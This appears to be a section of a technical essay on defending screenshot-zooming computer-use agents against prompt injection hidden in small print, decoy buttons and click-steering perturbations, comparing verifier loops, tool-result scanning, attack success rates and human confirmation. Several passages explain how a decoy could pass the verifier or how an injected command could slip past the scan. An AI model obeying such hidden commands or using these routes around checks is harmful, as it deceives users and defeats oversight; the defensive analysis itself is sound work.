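Rejecting all text that appears only when enlarged could catch commands hidden in small print, but it would also flag ordinary small print on harmless pages. Anthropic lists tab titles, line numbers and status-bar text among the things Claude zooms in to read, so this defence would raise false alarms in the cases where zooming is useful.

A workable test would have to check what the new text says and flag only instructions aimed at the agent. Such a test is a content scanner, which needs only the crop and can skip the comparison.

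Comparing click positions has a similar problem, because clicks can jump between views even when nobody has tampered with the screen. A jump could be a sign of an attack, since a perturbation that works in one view often fails in another. But when Wang and colleagues ran two zoom procedures on the untampered screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, the answers disagreed on 45% of targets with Qwen3-VL-8B and 34% with Qwen3-VL-32B. An agent that stopped at every disagreement would be nearly useless on such screens, so it would do better to look again. Agreement is only weak evidence that a screen is safe, since a good decoy can attract the click in every view.

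### Checks built for accuracy

Two of the loops from earlier sections check their own answers. GUI-Lens checks its crops, restarting from the full screen when it rejects one, and checks the final click in the same way. It marks the proposed region or point on the current image before prompting the model to check it. To help the model choose, a text-recognition program and a component detector first list the labels, buttons and icons on the screen with their positions.

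Fu and colleagues report gains on ScreenSpot-Pro from 45.9% to 78.9% for MiniMax-M3.1 and from 18.3% to 77.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Most of the gain seems to come from cropping rather than checking. In the 300-task test, removing the check lowered accuracy only slightly, while removing the crops lowered it by 10.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

AdaGround's check produces a score. The program draws a red circle at the proposed click and asks the model whether the circle is on the element in the instruction. It then takes the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

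v = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The model receives a square window centred on the click, enlarged to twice its size. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, this window covers 1,018 pixels on each side, regardless of which crop produced the answer.

AdaGround runs two procedures, one that adapts its crop to the target's estimated size and one that uses a fixed crop size. In the adaptive procedure, a new answer replaces the old one only if it scores at least as high. If the two procedures' final clicks are far enough apart to count as different answers, AdaGround picks the one with the higher score. If that score is below 0.99, it crosses out that location on the full screenshot and tells the model to try again. The new answer replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

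AdaGround can also abstain when a task allows refusal. The program checks whether anything on the whole screen fits the instruction and turns the result into a second score. If the average of this score and v is below 0.03, the agent does not click.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, AdaGround raised accuracy from 51.3% to 66.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 64.7% to 76.1% on OSWorld-G. With Qwen3-VL-32B, OSWorld-G accuracy rose from 71.8% to 79.3%. Abstaining worked less well. The smaller model declined only 15 of the 54 instructions whose target was missing, and the larger one declined 8. Both rarely refused valid instructions (0.8% and 0.4%), so the threshold favours clicking over abstaining. A developer worried about deception could raise it, but the agent would then refuse more valid instructions.

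Wang and colleagues' figures also imply that, when exactly one of Qwen3-VL-8B's two zoom procedures was right, the verifier picked the right answer about 77% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the procedures were right on 59.6% and 63.5% of targets, and at least one was right on 68.9%, so exactly one was right on 14.7%. The verifier's choices brought accuracy to about 65.5%. That is useful, but the verifier still chose wrongly in almost a quarter of those cases with no attacker involved.

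The checks take a lot of compute and time. AdaGround processes 6 to 12 times as many image tokens as a single look, and when its calls run one after another, it takes 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as a single fixed crop.

### Can the same content fool the verifier?

In both systems, the verifier is the same model that proposed the click, and it looks at the same screen. Neither paper tests an attack, so we can only infer from the designs how well these checks would resist one.

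A good decoy would probably pass a check on a second image, because the model has little reason to reject a fake button with the right label, colour and shape. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier's preference for a plausible but wrong element affects every decision the verifier controls. Many of those decisions are between two scores close to 1, so a decoy could win by a tiny margin. A decoy that scores at least 0.99 also prevents the retry.

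But if the decoy fails the check, both systems return to the full screen, where the correct button is visible again. AdaGround also marks the rejected location, which should make the model less likely to choose it again.

A computed perturbation that depends on exact alignment may stop working in AdaGround's verification window, which differs from the crop in size and position. GUI-Lens changes the image less, because it only adds a mark to the current image before checking the proposal. An attacker who knows about the AdaGround window could include it among the views used in expectation over transformation. The window's position would be fairly easy to predict, since it is always centred on the proposed click.

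Using a different model as the verifier should help more against perturbations than against decoys, because Ran and Zhao's steering attacks rarely transferred between models, while a convincing button may fool any model. Injected text could also influence the verifier if the text falls inside the window, but the program reads only a yes or no from the verifier, so it would not carry out other commands.

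Evidence from outside the screenshot would be more independent. A browser has a record of where a link leads, even if the button's appearance doesn't show it. Anthropic offers a browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself, and recommends it for tasks that stay inside web pages. The tool could expose some false labels, but the agent would also read invisible text in the page's code, where many website owners hide instructions.

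### Scanning what the tools return

Anthropic's automatic scan of tool results almost certainly covers zoomed images, although the documentation doesn't mention them. Screenshots and zooms are the only actions whose results must include an image, and the developer's program returns both the same way.

If a developer builds a loop like ZoomClick around Claude and sends the crops as ordinary images instead of tool results, the documented scan may not apply to them.

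The scan also comes too late to stop a click if the click follows in the same batch of actions as the zoom that reveals an injected command. Developers can limit Claude to one action per response, but every action then needs its own round trip.

Anthropic says the scan may not suit applications where no person is available to confirm a flagged instruction, and developers can ask to have it turned off. The scan looks for injected instructions, so it would probably miss a perturbation that only changes where the agent clicks, or a fake button with an ordinary label.

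The published results show that safeguards can make a large difference in a browser. Anthropic tested older Claude models against an attacker who adapted to their responses and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
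| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Newer models do better still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

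A defence that works in a browser may not work on a desktop. SuperAlign, a website that reproduces Anthropic's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single attack attempt against a computer use agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat similarly reports that persistent attackers got through more than half the time.

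The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. The measured rate after 200 attempts was lower, which suggests that attacks failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. The browser table counts individual attacks, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the success rate after 200 attempts.

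None of these figures distinguishes instructions large enough to read in the overview from those legible only after zooming in. A test would need to include the same instruction at both sizes and record whether the agent zoomed in on it, whether the classifier flagged it and whether the agent obeyed it.

### Using one frame for every view

Developers can also cut every crop from one stored screenshot. This stops an attacker from showing one page in the overview and another in the crop, and it prevents accidental mismatches when a page shifts. A 3840 × 2160 frame takes only about 25 megabytes uncompressed, so storage is rarely a problem.

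But the stored frame gets older with each look, and the click lands on the live page, which may have changed. A program could reduce this risk by comparing the area around the target with the stored copy just before clicking, as Xu did, although this would miss a transparent layer. Animated pages would probably cause false alarms, and a small delay would remain between the comparison and the click.

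### Keeping the overview beside the crop

Showing the model both the overview and the crop keeps clues such as headings and the browser's address bar available when the crop leaves them out. For newer Claude models, the overview of a 3840 × 2160 screen adds 4,784 tokens each time the program resends it.

More context doesn't always help. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did much worse when it also received its previous image and click, so a loop may need a model trained to use both the overview and the crop. Keeping the overview also keeps any injected text in it, including text that appeared only because the screenshot shrank. A developer could tell the model to use the native-resolution crop for small details and the overview for layout, but this instruction would need testing.

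### Limiting or disabling zooms

A limit on zooms protects against pages designed to waste the agent's time and money. Fu and colleagues compared limits of two and four crops, both with the verification step, on 300 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks with GPT-5.5. Lowering the limit from four to two reduced accuracy by 0.33 percentage points (one task) and delay by 25.6%. Two crops without verification improved accuracy by 10.34 points over a single look and took 1.27 times as long.

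Limiting the number of looks also gives the agent fewer chances to read a command hidden in small print. But the first crop may already contain the command, so a low limit offers little protection against one placed next to the target.

Turning zoom off, which Anthropic allows, removes that risk completely, but the agent becomes less accurate on small targets and loses the chance to detect an image whose content changes when it is shrunk. Turning it off makes more sense on a 1920 × 1080 display, where newer Claude models already receive every pixel, than on a large professional desktop.

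### Showing the user the crop

If a program shows the user the enlarged crop, they may easily read small text that they would overlook on the monitor. Also showing the exact overview sent to the model can reveal text that appears only when the image is shrunk. Neither image would help the user notice a subtle perturbation, and a convincing fake button could fool them too.

The main drawback of showing users every crop is the attention it demands. A loop that makes two crops per click would produce 100 in a 50-click task, and few users would examine them all. The fine-print experiment suggests that making text visible isn't enough. Showing only the relevant crop before an important action would be more manageable, and the program could save the others for an investigator.

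### Confirming consequential actions

Anthropic recommends asking a person to confirm purchases, acceptance of terms and other decisions with real consequences. Confirmation can stop the damage whether the agent misread a label, obeyed an injected command or clicked in the wrong place because of a perturbation. Each confirmation takes time, and a user who sees too many may start approving them automatically.

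The confirmation can't rely only on the agent's description, because an agent deceived by a fake button will probably describe the button wrongly too. For a payment, the program could show the recipient and amount from the payment service, and for a link, the destination reported by the browser.

When Claude requests several actions together, the developer's program should check each one before carrying it out, because a single batch can complete a whole transaction. The page can also change while the user is deciding whether to approve an action, so the program should check the screen again after approval and ask for a new confirmation if the target, recipient or price has changed.
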